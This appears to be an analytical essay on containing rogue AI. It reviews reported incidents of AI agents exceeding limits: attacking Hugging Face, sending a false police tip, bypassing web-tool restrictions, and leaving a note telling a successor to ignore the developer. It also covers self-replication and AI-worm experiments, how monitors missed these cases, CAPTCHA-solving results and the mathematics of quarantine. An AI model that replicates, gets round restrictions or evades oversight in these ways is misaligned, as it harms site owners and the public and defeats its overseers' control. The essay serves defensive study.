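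Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also mostly concerns connected models. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that the owner had restricted, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect, and it considers them much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

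The post does not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves as one. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

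No barrier failed in Philadelphia, since filling in a form is an ordinary thing to do on a connected computer. Claude did defeat a restriction when it got around the limits on its web tool. Those workarounds count against partial isolation, in which an AI is online but may do only certain things, but they have no bearing on an AI with no connection.

### How long it took anyone to notice

The detection lag is the time between the start of unwanted activity and its discovery. In the cases with published dates, it ranged from days to months.

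| Incident | Internet access | Began | Developer noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Isolation overcome | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | Deliberate | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July disclosure | Misconfigured | April | 23 July | About 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | Misconfigured | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

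The Hugging Face figure is the most favourable to OpenAI because it is measured from the first action the victim could recover. Counting from the behaviour OpenAI traces to May would give about two months.

The public can wait even longer. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it and 81 days after Claude sent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

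Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises, in Romanian, six incident reports that OpenAI published. On 15 May a model looking for revenue figures used access keys that other people had accidentally left in public. OpenAI found out ten days later. On 18 July an unreleased model inserted instructions unrelated to its task into its own working notes, including one telling its successor to ignore the developer. Staff discovered this 22 days later, on 9 August. The second incident did not require an internet connection, so a disconnected model still needs to be watched.

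Most of these discoveries came from people searching old records. Anthropic found its misconfigured tests because a competitor's accident prompted it to search, and it found the January case only because it was preparing files for someone else. Without Hugging Face's disclosure and the attention it drew, some of the lags would probably have been longer.

The published detection lags may also understate how long other incidents will take to find, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public. That count includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to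 have harmed anyone.

Detection can improve quickly once a company makes it a priority. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic has since built a monitor meant to block an escape attempt, or unexpected internet access, before it takes effect. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A company relying only on another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that monitor too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

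### Disconnecting the tests again

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already disconnected its models when it resumed training after its pause. Both companies have gone back to isolating models they had previously let online. They could do this on their own because they control the machines that run the tests and the training. This counts against the strict claim that isolation is possible only before connection, at least while a system is still hosted.

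The change does not apply to the Claude that customers use, which still works on the live web. Offline testing requires copies of real websites, and someone has to decide what to copy. Before a model filled in a form on a police website, nobody at Anthropic had thought to forbid it.

Even after deciding to turn off access, someone has to do it correctly. Anthropic had decided that its hacking tests would run offline, and had told the models so, but the connection stayed open for months. To find out whether an environment is isolated, a tester has to try to reach the internet from inside it, and try again whenever a supplier changes something.

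## How fast an AI could spread and how complete a quarantine must be

An ordinary computer worm may be only a few kilobytes long, and it runs on almost any machine it can break into. An AI model is far larger and can run on another machine only if that machine has the weights, software to run them, and enough fast memory to hold them.

### What a copy needs

The weights of a large model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 4.2 trillion bits, or 525 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection that carries one gigabit per second would take 70 minutes. The receiving machine must then fit them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes, six are too few, and seven leave only 35 gigabytes for everything else the model has to keep in memory.

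Seventy minutes is a minor obstacle. Seven linked accelerators are a serious one, because few people outside data centres and research laboratories own such a machine. Smaller models need much less:

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 80 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 1 |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 minute 48 seconds | 1 |
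| 122 billion | 61 GB | 8 minutes | 1 |
| 744 billion | 372 GB | 50 minutes | 5 |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 70 minutes | 7 |

These are minimum figures, because many copies in circulation are less compressed. GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's October tests, takes up more than a terabyte, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

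A machine with enough memory may still be too slow to be of much use. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic spread a model across 15 television boxes, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and a job that needs 100,000 tokens takes about three days. This fits the estimate in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that an AI worm spreading across such devices would need days to copy itself.

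A model's size also makes copying it conspicuous, at least in principle. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) thinks defenders would easily detect the covert spread of a current large model, although better hardware and algorithms may change that. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) are less confident in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They agree that big transfers, unusual chip use and newly started model servers leave traces, but companies that work with AI move large models every day. A 500-gigabyte upload would look very odd from a dentist's office but might not from a cloud provider. The dentist's office also has no accelerators, and a large model's arrival would attract the least attention in places that have the hardware to run it.

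An AI agent can act on many computers without copying its weights to them. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while the models behind them ran on infrastructure OpenAI was using for its tests. A message or command takes up only a few kilobytes, so an AI that never leaves its developer's machines can still reach millions of others. A connected AI may therefore be causing harm even when there are no large file transfers. Without such transfers, though, the developer can still stop the model. The rest of this section covers cases in which copies have spread beyond the developer's reach.

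### What the replication tests found

METR described the danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was then a forecast about future systems. AI companies also treated it as a warning sign, but they have since relaxed their rules on it, while models have become much better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

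The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the longest record of AI models' ability to replicate themselves. The institute tests separate skills, such as obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Average success on 11 of its 20 tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. The strongest models did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. An average over separate skills overstates the chance of replicating successfully, because an AI must complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If an escape took four independent steps and each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time.

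Later experiments combined the steps. In Pan and colleagues' *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the best two systems copied themselves in 70% of attempts. But Air and colleagues point out that the agents already had access to the target machine.

Air and colleagues, of the research organisation Palisade, required the agent to break into a server before it could copy itself. They gave it one prompt and a target server with a deliberately vulnerable website, and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

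| Model | Runs that gained full control of the server | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Breaking into this server was the easy part for the Claude models. Opus 4 took control of it in all 36 runs but finished only two, so nearly all the improvement over the next nine months came in moving files and getting a model server to start. Developers are training their models to do this kind of ordinary systems administration well for customers, so a company could hardly remove the skill without making its product worse.

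Claude has no access to its own weights, so in these runs it copied Qwen's, which anyone can download. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs another developer's model. Claude could spread itself only if its weights leaked first. The two Qwen models did copy themselves. The larger one refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so leaving out refusals makes it look more willing than it was.

The experiment then tested whether a copy could make another copy. In a single demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. In repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, 19% succeeded at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each stage got only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three, but a real copy could try again.

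Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally install, and the prompt named the server to attack. A copy of the larger model took up about 119 gigabytes, and the copies needed servers with powerful graphics chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably the shortage of such servers that are reachable and vulnerable.

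### The AI-driven worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let the AI search for targets itself. They ran 15 seven-day trials of a worm driven by a freely downloadable model, each in a sealed imitation of a company network with 33 machines. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and took about five days to reach half. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations.

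The model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, but most of the machines didn't have one. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their questions to a machine that could run the model. This lets the worm use a cheap camera or an old office computer as a foothold, so there can be many more infected machines than copies of the weights.

Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model had made mistakes in its own code. Other copies then tried the same machine in a different way until one got through. Once a copy had control, it replicated in 88% of cases, using tools that Guan and colleagues had written because the model was clumsy at this step without them.

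The set-up helped the worm in several ways. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and nobody was defending the network. The researchers had only 30 suitable chips for 15 networks, so the copies shared a pool of chips outside the imitation company and did not have to set up their own models as they spread. In a separate test, a copy that already had full access to a machine with a suitable chip installed and started the model there in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

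That shortcut also weakens Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm has no single point whose removal would halt it. In the main runs, every copy sent its queries back up the line to the first attacking machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting that one machine would apparently have left all the other copies without access to a model. The researchers designed the worm to switch between many hosts, and it might well do so, but these runs did not test that.

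### What Anthropic's October tests add

Anthropic's demonstration also relied on a model running elsewhere. GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware, the model ran on a separate server and, instead of copying itself, installed a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, on each device. The smaller model played no part in the spreading. In a separate test, a model with nine billion parameters set itself up on eight of nine kinds of hardware, but no small model completed the whole sequence.

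The models that can finish the job do not fit on cheap devices, though Anthropic expects that to change soon. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings matched similar recent work but that nobody had verified them independently. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of speed and reach rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet.

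Together, the tests indicate that models anyone can download can already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines with good chips. No test has shown a leading company's model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, or any model spreading through an actively defended network.

### The share that defenders must block

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the number of people each patient infects. The same number works for copies of an AI. Suppose each copy makes R further copies, on average, before somebody removes it. If defenders block a share q of those copies, each one makes only R × (1 − q). The population shrinks if that product is below 1, which requires

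q > 1 − 1/R.

Defenders must block more than 50% of new copies if R = 2, more than 90% if R = 10, and more than 98% if R = 50.

A small difference in q matters a great deal near the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 copies at first and R = 2. If defenders block 40% of new copies, each copy makes 1.2 others on average, and after ten generations there are about 6,200. If they block 60%, each makes 0.8, and after ten generations there are about 107. An imperfect quarantine can therefore eliminate the AI, but it can take a long time. Even with 60% blocked, the expected number of copies takes 31 generations to fall below one.

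The share of networks that join a quarantine limits q. Suppose that 80% of the world's networks join, each blocks 95% of attempts, and the AI tries all networks equally. Then q is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. This is just enough for R = 4, which needs 75%, but R = 10 needs 90%. Even perfect filters would only raise q to 80%, so containing an AI with R = 10 would require bringing in more networks or lowering R.

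Air and colleagues give figures that allow a rough estimate of R, the number of new copies each copy makes. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If 6% succeeded, as at the third machine in their laboratory chain, R would be about 14, and defenders would have to block about 93% of new copies to stop the spread.

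A less complete quarantine can be enough if defenders find and remove copies quickly. If they removed each copy after one day, it would make 24 attempts, R would fall to about 1.4, and blocking 31% of attempts would be enough.

The estimate of 14 also assumes that a copy finds a fresh, suitable server every hour, which is unrealistic today. If it found only one a week, it would make about 1.4 attempts in its ten days. With a 6% success rate, R would be 0.09 and the AI would die out even without a quarantine. With the 81% success rate that Opus 4.6 achieved, R would be about 1.2 and the population would grow slowly. The result depends heavily on how often a copy would find a usable server on the real internet, which nobody has measured.

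### What a delay costs

If each copy keeps making others at a steady rate, the population doubles at regular intervals. The table shows how many times larger it becomes during detection delays of 8 and 72 days. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face eight days after they entered the company's production systems, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident involved copies spreading. The doubling times are assumptions chosen only to show the effect.

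| Assumed doubling time | After 8 days | After 72 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3 times | 21,600 times |
| 10 days | 1.7 times | 147 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 5.3 times |

If the number of copies doubles every ten days, 100 copies become about 174 after eight days and about 14,700 after 72 days. An eight-day delay leaves defenders with roughly the same problem, but a 72-day delay may turn a problem that one team could handle by visiting each machine into one for several governments.

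Growth may not be exponential. In the worm experiment, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. If the worm kept up the pace of its first five days, about three machines a day, it would infect about 25 more machines during an eight-day delay and about 230 more during a 72-day delay. Quoting a doubling time for a rogue AI assumes exponential growth, which the best experiment so far did not show, though its network of 33 machines was too small to settle what would happen on the internet.

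### What earlier worms teach

Defenders have faced the quarantine problem before, with computer worms that spread much faster. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 machines in less than a day. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated what containing such a worm would have taken. They compared blocking traffic from the addresses of machines known to be infected with filtering out traffic that matches a known pattern in the worm's code.

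They found that even if every network took part, address blocking had to begin within about 20 minutes of an infection, while pattern filtering could wait about two hours. Filtering allows more time because one pattern covers every infected machine, whereas a blocklist needs a new entry for each. More aggressive worms left even less time. When only some networks took part, the filters had to cover nearly all the paths across the internet, which is another form of the ceiling on q. People cannot react within 20 minutes across thousands of organisations, so only an automatic system could have met that deadline.

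An AI worm that needs days to cross one company's network gives defenders far longer to respond, as Guan and colleagues point out. They attribute the slowness to the hundreds of model calls needed for each target, and they expect the time to shrink as chips and models improve. Pattern filtering would probably work less well against their worm than it did in the simulations, because the worm writes a new attack for each machine instead of repeating one.

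The simple threshold also treats all machines as equally connected. Real networks have a few hubs with an enormous number of links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, showed how much this matters. In their model an infection persists if its rate of spread along each link, divided by the rate at which machines recover, exceeds

⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where k is the number of links a machine has and the brackets mean an average over all machines. Squaring gives the hubs a huge weight. Suppose 1,000 machines have four links each. The threshold is 4/16, or 25%. Now give 990 of them two links and the other ten 200 links. The average is still almost exactly four, but the average of the squares jumps to 404 and the threshold falls to 1%. In an infinitely large network of the kind they studied it falls to zero, so an infection can persist however slowly it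 spreads.

Hubs are few and easy to find, which helps a quarantine. Dezső and Barabási (2002) showed in *Halting Viruses in Scale-Free Networks* that treating the most connected machines first restores a threshold. In the example, if machines link up at random, protecting the ten hubs removes about half the links of the other machines and raises the threshold to around 67%. Protecting ten machines chosen at random would have almost no effect.

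For an AI, the hubs might be cloud companies, email providers and the sites that store models and software. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so that site alone could have closed that route. Denying the AI computing power also relies on controlling hubs. This approach works less well against a worm that picks internet addresses at random, because such a worm does not follow the links between machines and so does not need hubs. Hubs are also the services that most people use, so shutting one down would be much more disruptive than securing it.

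### The remainder after a clean-up

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, spread to millions of machines and persisted for years after a quarantine had mostly worked. An alliance of companies and researchers took control of the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the people behind the worm eventually abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined the clean-up six years later and found nearly a million machines still infected. National centres set up to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference. The infection disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

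Nobody resisted the cleanup during those six years. Owners did not know their computers were infected or did not care, since the machines usually worked well enough. Some internet providers may have decided that an abandoned botnet was not worth contacting their customers about. A household whose television box runs part of an AI would have as little reason to act as those owners did.

The machines still infected with Conficker did little harm because they never received orders. Copies of an AI that can make their own decisions would not need orders and could start to spread again. Even clearing 92% of a botnet in two weeks, as internet providers did with Mirai, would leave 160,000 infected devices out of two million. With the assumed doubling time of ten days, the remaining 8% would grow back to the original number in about 36 days. Removing copies once therefore only gains time. To end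 the spread, defenders must also keep R × (1 − q) below 1 until the last copy is gone, for instance by repairing the weakness that let the AI in. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of their worm could take over machines that had already been cleaned.

### Where the comparison with worms fails

In some respects an AI is easier to stop than past computer worms. Its files are millions of times larger than those of Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001. It also needs scarce chips and a lot of power, and it runs very slowly on weak hardware. A quarantine that would have been far too late for Code Red could be in time to contain an AI that takes days to make each copy. These limits affect large models more than small ones, so the AI systems with the most dangerous abilities are, for now, among the least able to spread.

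In other respects an AI is harder to stop. Engineers could stop an ordinary worm by repairing the few flaws it was written to use. The worm in the 2026 experiment looked for whatever flaw a machine had, so repairing one would leave it with others to try. It also took over machines through three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts once it could read the published warnings.

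Repeated attempts make an AI more likely to get past a quarantine, as they do with a sandbox, but the formula assumes that a blocked attempt is never retried. If a defence stops 90% of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will get through 65% of the time. A value of q measured from single attempts would therefore make the quarantine look much stronger than it is.

Copies of an AI might also evolve to escape the quarantine, as organisms do. Hintze argues that they would not evolve by simply copying their weights, because a file copy is exact and evolution needs variation. When he had very small models copy their weights with deliberate changes, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled. A large model could in theory introduce variation by training a successor on its own answers, but each copy would take billions of tokens and days of computing,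 which Hintze considers technically and economically infeasible for now.

Copies can improve without evolving, however. When Anthropic gave new copies the records of what their predecessors had done, their success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, although the weights stayed the same, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report. If an AI can leave its copies a written account of which defences failed, which a biological virus cannot do, R may rise during the outbreak, and a quarantine that was sufficient in the first week may no longer be so in the tenth.

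## Whether an AI can be blocked without blocking people

To block an AI without blocking people, defenders need a test that distinguishes the AI's accounts, traffic or machines from everyone else's. Any such test will miss some of the AI's accounts and reject some people. People would vastly outnumber a rogue AI's accounts, at least at first, so even a small error rate can block a very large number of people.

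### What a 99% test would do

Suppose an online service has 1 billion human users and a rogue AI runs 100,000 accounts on it. A test catches 99% of the AI's accounts and wrongly rejects 1% of people. It would

- remove 99,000 AI accounts
- leave 1,000 AI accounts running
- block 10 million people.

About 101 people lose access for each AI account removed, and fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked accounts belongs to the AI. This happens because the service started with 10,000 people for every AI account:

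people blocked per AI account removed = (people ÷ AI accounts) × (share of people rejected ÷ share of AI accounts caught).

The same test would look more accurate if the AI had more accounts. With 10 million AI accounts, it would block only about one person for each AI account it removed, but it would still block 10 million people.

Giving a second test to everyone who fails the first would block fewer people. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the number of people blocked would fall from 10 million to 100,000, and the service would still remove about 98,000 AI accounts. But the mistakes would probably be related, since someone who fails a visual puzzle because of poor eyesight is likely to fail another one. If half of the wrongly rejected people failed again, 5 million would remain blocked. The service could let all 10 million appeal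 to a human reviewer, but at five minutes each, the appeals would take more than 800,000 hours.

Whether the 1,000 remaining AI accounts matter depends on how quickly the AI can replace the ones it lost. If it can open new accounts freely and each has a 1% chance of passing, it needs about 100 attempts for every account that gets through. A program can make those attempts much faster than a person could, so the service must also limit how often anyone can try.

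### Moving the threshold

Most tests produce a score, and the service chooses the score at which it starts blocking. A stricter threshold catches more of the AI's accounts but also rejects more people.

The table shows how much this choice can achieve if the scores of people and AIs follow bell curves of the same width. In the "far apart" column, the averages are 4.65 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), which gives the 99% test above. In the last column, the AI has learned to behave more like a person, and the averages are only one standard deviation apart.

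| People rejected | People blocked | AI accounts left, scores far apart | AI accounts left, scores close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | About 40 | 61,100 |
| 1% | 10 million | 1,000 | 90,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 5,900 | 98,200 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 17,500 | 99,700 |

When the scores are far apart, the loosest threshold is quite attractive because it removes more than 80% of the AI's accounts and blocks little more than one person for each account removed. No threshold in the table is acceptable when the scores are close together. To catch 99% of the AI's accounts, the service would then have to block 908 million of its 1 billion users.

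If the scores overlap completely, the test rejects people and AIs at the same rate wherever the service puts the threshold. Removing half of the AI's accounts would mean blocking half of all people, or 10,000 people for each AI account removed. Blocking accounts at random would work equally well. The service would need different evidence to tell AIs from people.

### How well CAPTCHAs tell people from machines

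The most familiar test of this kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, 2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 of them. Depending on the type, people took between 3.6 and 42.7 seconds on average and got 50% to 85% right. The best published attacks on the same types were 85% to 100% accurate. This comparison somewhat overstates the programs' advantage, because the attack figures come from other studies and each attack was built for a particular puzzle. Still, by 2023 programs were often better than people at solving CAPTCHAs.

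*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) later reported a similar result for one common product. A bot and a human needed about the same number of challenges to pass, with no statistically significant difference.

Some people also give up. In the study by Searles and colleagues, between 18% and 45% of participants left after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the pay and the set-up. They were online workers doing a small paid task, so they lost little by leaving, and someone trying to reach a bank account would presumably persist. But people who give up lose access too, so a service that counts only failures will underestimate the harm.

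CAPTCHAs burden some people more than others. Solving time rose on average by 0.09 seconds for each year of a participant's age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Blind people cannot see the usual puzzles and depend on alternatives such as audio. Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested audio CAPTCHAs on more than 150 people in 2009 and found them clearly harder and slower than visual ones for both blind and sighted people. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 real users at a large university, concludes that organisations should stop using reCAPTCHAv2 and similar technology.

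General-purpose AI models did worse on newer puzzles than the specialised attacks suggest. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 59.9%. Special training raised the success rate of a freely available 32-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a single good chip, from 39.3% to 84.2%. The general models therefore seem to do worse because they lack this training.

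A test can also examine how someone reaches the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of puzzle. Eight of the types also had a version that checked the process, for example whether clicks and drags looked plausible and whether each move obeyed the puzzle's rules. The table gives the four best models' scores on those eight types.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid process |
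|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

This is the best recent evidence that a test can still separate people from machines. But the models had no special training for these checks, and the 32-billion-parameter model shows how much training can change. Even with a 45% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. A check on mouse movements can also reject people who use a keyboard, a screen reader or a device that moves the pointer for them, because their movements look unusual too.

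AI models have improved since then. *TuringSpace* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other current models on interactive CAPTCHAs. Its instructions tell the models that the user has authorised them to solve the puzzles. The researchers also prepared a reply for any Claude model that stopped to ask, assuring it that the puzzle protects no real website. Some of the protection a CAPTCHA gives today may therefore come from models' reluctance to solve it. A rogue AI might not share that reluctance, and anyone with a model's weights can try to train it away.

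### Personhood credentials

If AI can imitate people online, a service could ask for proof of personhood that doesn't depend on on-screen behavior. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing which person. They argue that such a proof can rely on AI being unable to pass for a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

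A personhood credential would work roughly as follows.

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have no credential from it already.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone or another device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
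4. The device also creates a pseudonym for that website. The same person always gets the same pseudonym there, so one credential cannot support thousands of accounts on one site. The person has a different pseudonym on every other site, so the sites cannot combine their records to follow them around.

An AI would need a credential for each account, so imitating people better would not be enough to pass the test. With 1,000 stolen credentials, it could open at most 1,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person. Adler and colleagues claim only that a credential shows there is a person behind the account, not that a human wrote a particular message.

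The number of people wrongly blocked then depends on how many lack a credential. If 5% of the billion users in the example had none, a service that required one would block 50 million people, five times as many as the 99% test. Requiring a credential would block fewer people than the test only if more than 99% of users had one.

A service could avoid most of this harm by making the credential optional. It would let in anyone who has one and give the 99% test to everybody else. With 95% coverage, 50 million people would take the test and 500,000 would fail it, compared with 10 million if everyone took it. The test would still catch 99,000 of the AI's accounts, provided that the AI had no credentials. The strongest argument for credentials is that they can reduce the harm to people before everyone has adopted them.

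### What exists, and who is left out

No personhood credential is close to universal. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues one to people who let a device scan their irises, and it had verified more than ten million by 2025. That is about 1% of the users in the example. Spain's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting scans there in 2024. European Union law requires each member country to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which will let people prove facts such as their age without showing a whole document. But proving someone's age does not necessarily limit them to one account per site, so the wallets would need further rules and software to do that.

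In 2022, Apple introduced a more limited proof, which shows that a request to a website comes from a genuine Apple device. Its purpose is to let the device's owner see fewer CAPTCHAs. An AI that had taken over such a device would have the same proof.

People who already have trouble proving who they are are the most likely to lack a credential. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many of them are probably offline already, so fewer would lose access they now have. Others have papers but no suitable phone, share a phone with their family, or live far from an office that issues credentials. Refugees and dissidents may have documents but good reason not to show them to a government. Allowing several issuers would help these groups, but one person could then collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit on accounts.

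### An AI behind a real person

A personhood credential cannot stop a person from lending an account to an AI. The issuer has checked a real person, and the credential and its mathematical proof are valid, but the AI carries out all the account's later activity. The person may sympathize with the AI, need the money, or believe they are working for an ordinary company. Searles and colleagues describe a precedent, CAPTCHA farms, where people solve puzzles for bots all day for low pay.

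The credential still makes such an operation more expensive. To run 100,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person, the AI would need 100,000 willing people. At a hypothetical $20 each, that would cost $2 million. A small group of criminals might not be able to afford that, but a capable AI that earns or steals money could. Any recruit could also report the AI, so its chances of staying hidden fall as it recruits more people. Neither obstacle matters much for an AI that needs only ten accounts.

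Privacy protections make it harder to stop the use of lent accounts. A website that detects a lent account can ban its pseudonym, but it cannot warn other sites, because the credential is designed to prevent them from recognising the same person. If the issuer could cancel the credential everywhere, defenders could act faster, but a government could use the same power to silence critics. Asking the person to show their face at each login would not solve the problem either, since someone paid to help can do that.

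### Agents that work for their users

Most people who let an AI use their accounts do nothing wrong. They ask an assistant to compare prices or book a table, and it visits websites for them. A service that correctly identified this traffic as automated and blocked it would still cut off a legitimate user.

Automated traffic is now too common to be suspicious in itself. Bots made 57.5% of web requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures cited by Shrivastava in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. Cloudflare's chief executive said this was the first time that bots had overtaken people. *Cloudflare CEO* points out that the figure is a share of requests, not visitors, and an agent may open dozens of pages to answer one question, so it does not show that most visitors are machines. The bot share is 31.6% in Malaysia but 76.4% in neighbouring Singapore,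 so a blocking rule that works tolerably in one country could work badly in the other.

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells protection against bots, estimates that automated traffic made up more than 53% of all traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that harmful bots account for 40% of all traffic in the same data. If both figures are right, a service that blocked all automation would stop a great deal of abuse, but about a quarter of the traffic it blocked would be harmless, including traffic from search engines and tools that check whether websites are working. Imperva's report now treats AI agents as a separate category from good and bad bots, because legitimate and malicious automation use the same channels and infrastructure.

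The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, involves such an agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that Comet accessed private accounts covertly and posed a security risk. It also claims that the agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents because they don't look at Amazon's advertising.

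In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, but an appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. The court reasoned that, under the computer-hacking law Amazon relied on, Perplexity's users had "accessed" the site through the agent, but Perplexity itself had not (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September it left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

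The ruling is preliminary and concerns one American law. It lifted a ban on Perplexity but did not require Amazon to make its site work with agents. However, it treats the agent's visit as the customer's own, so a shop can't decide whether to allow a visit just by checking whether the visitor is a person or an AI. Amazon would need to know whether the customer had authorised this agent to make this purchase, and an order placed by a rogue AI in a hijacked account could look exactly like one the customer had requested.

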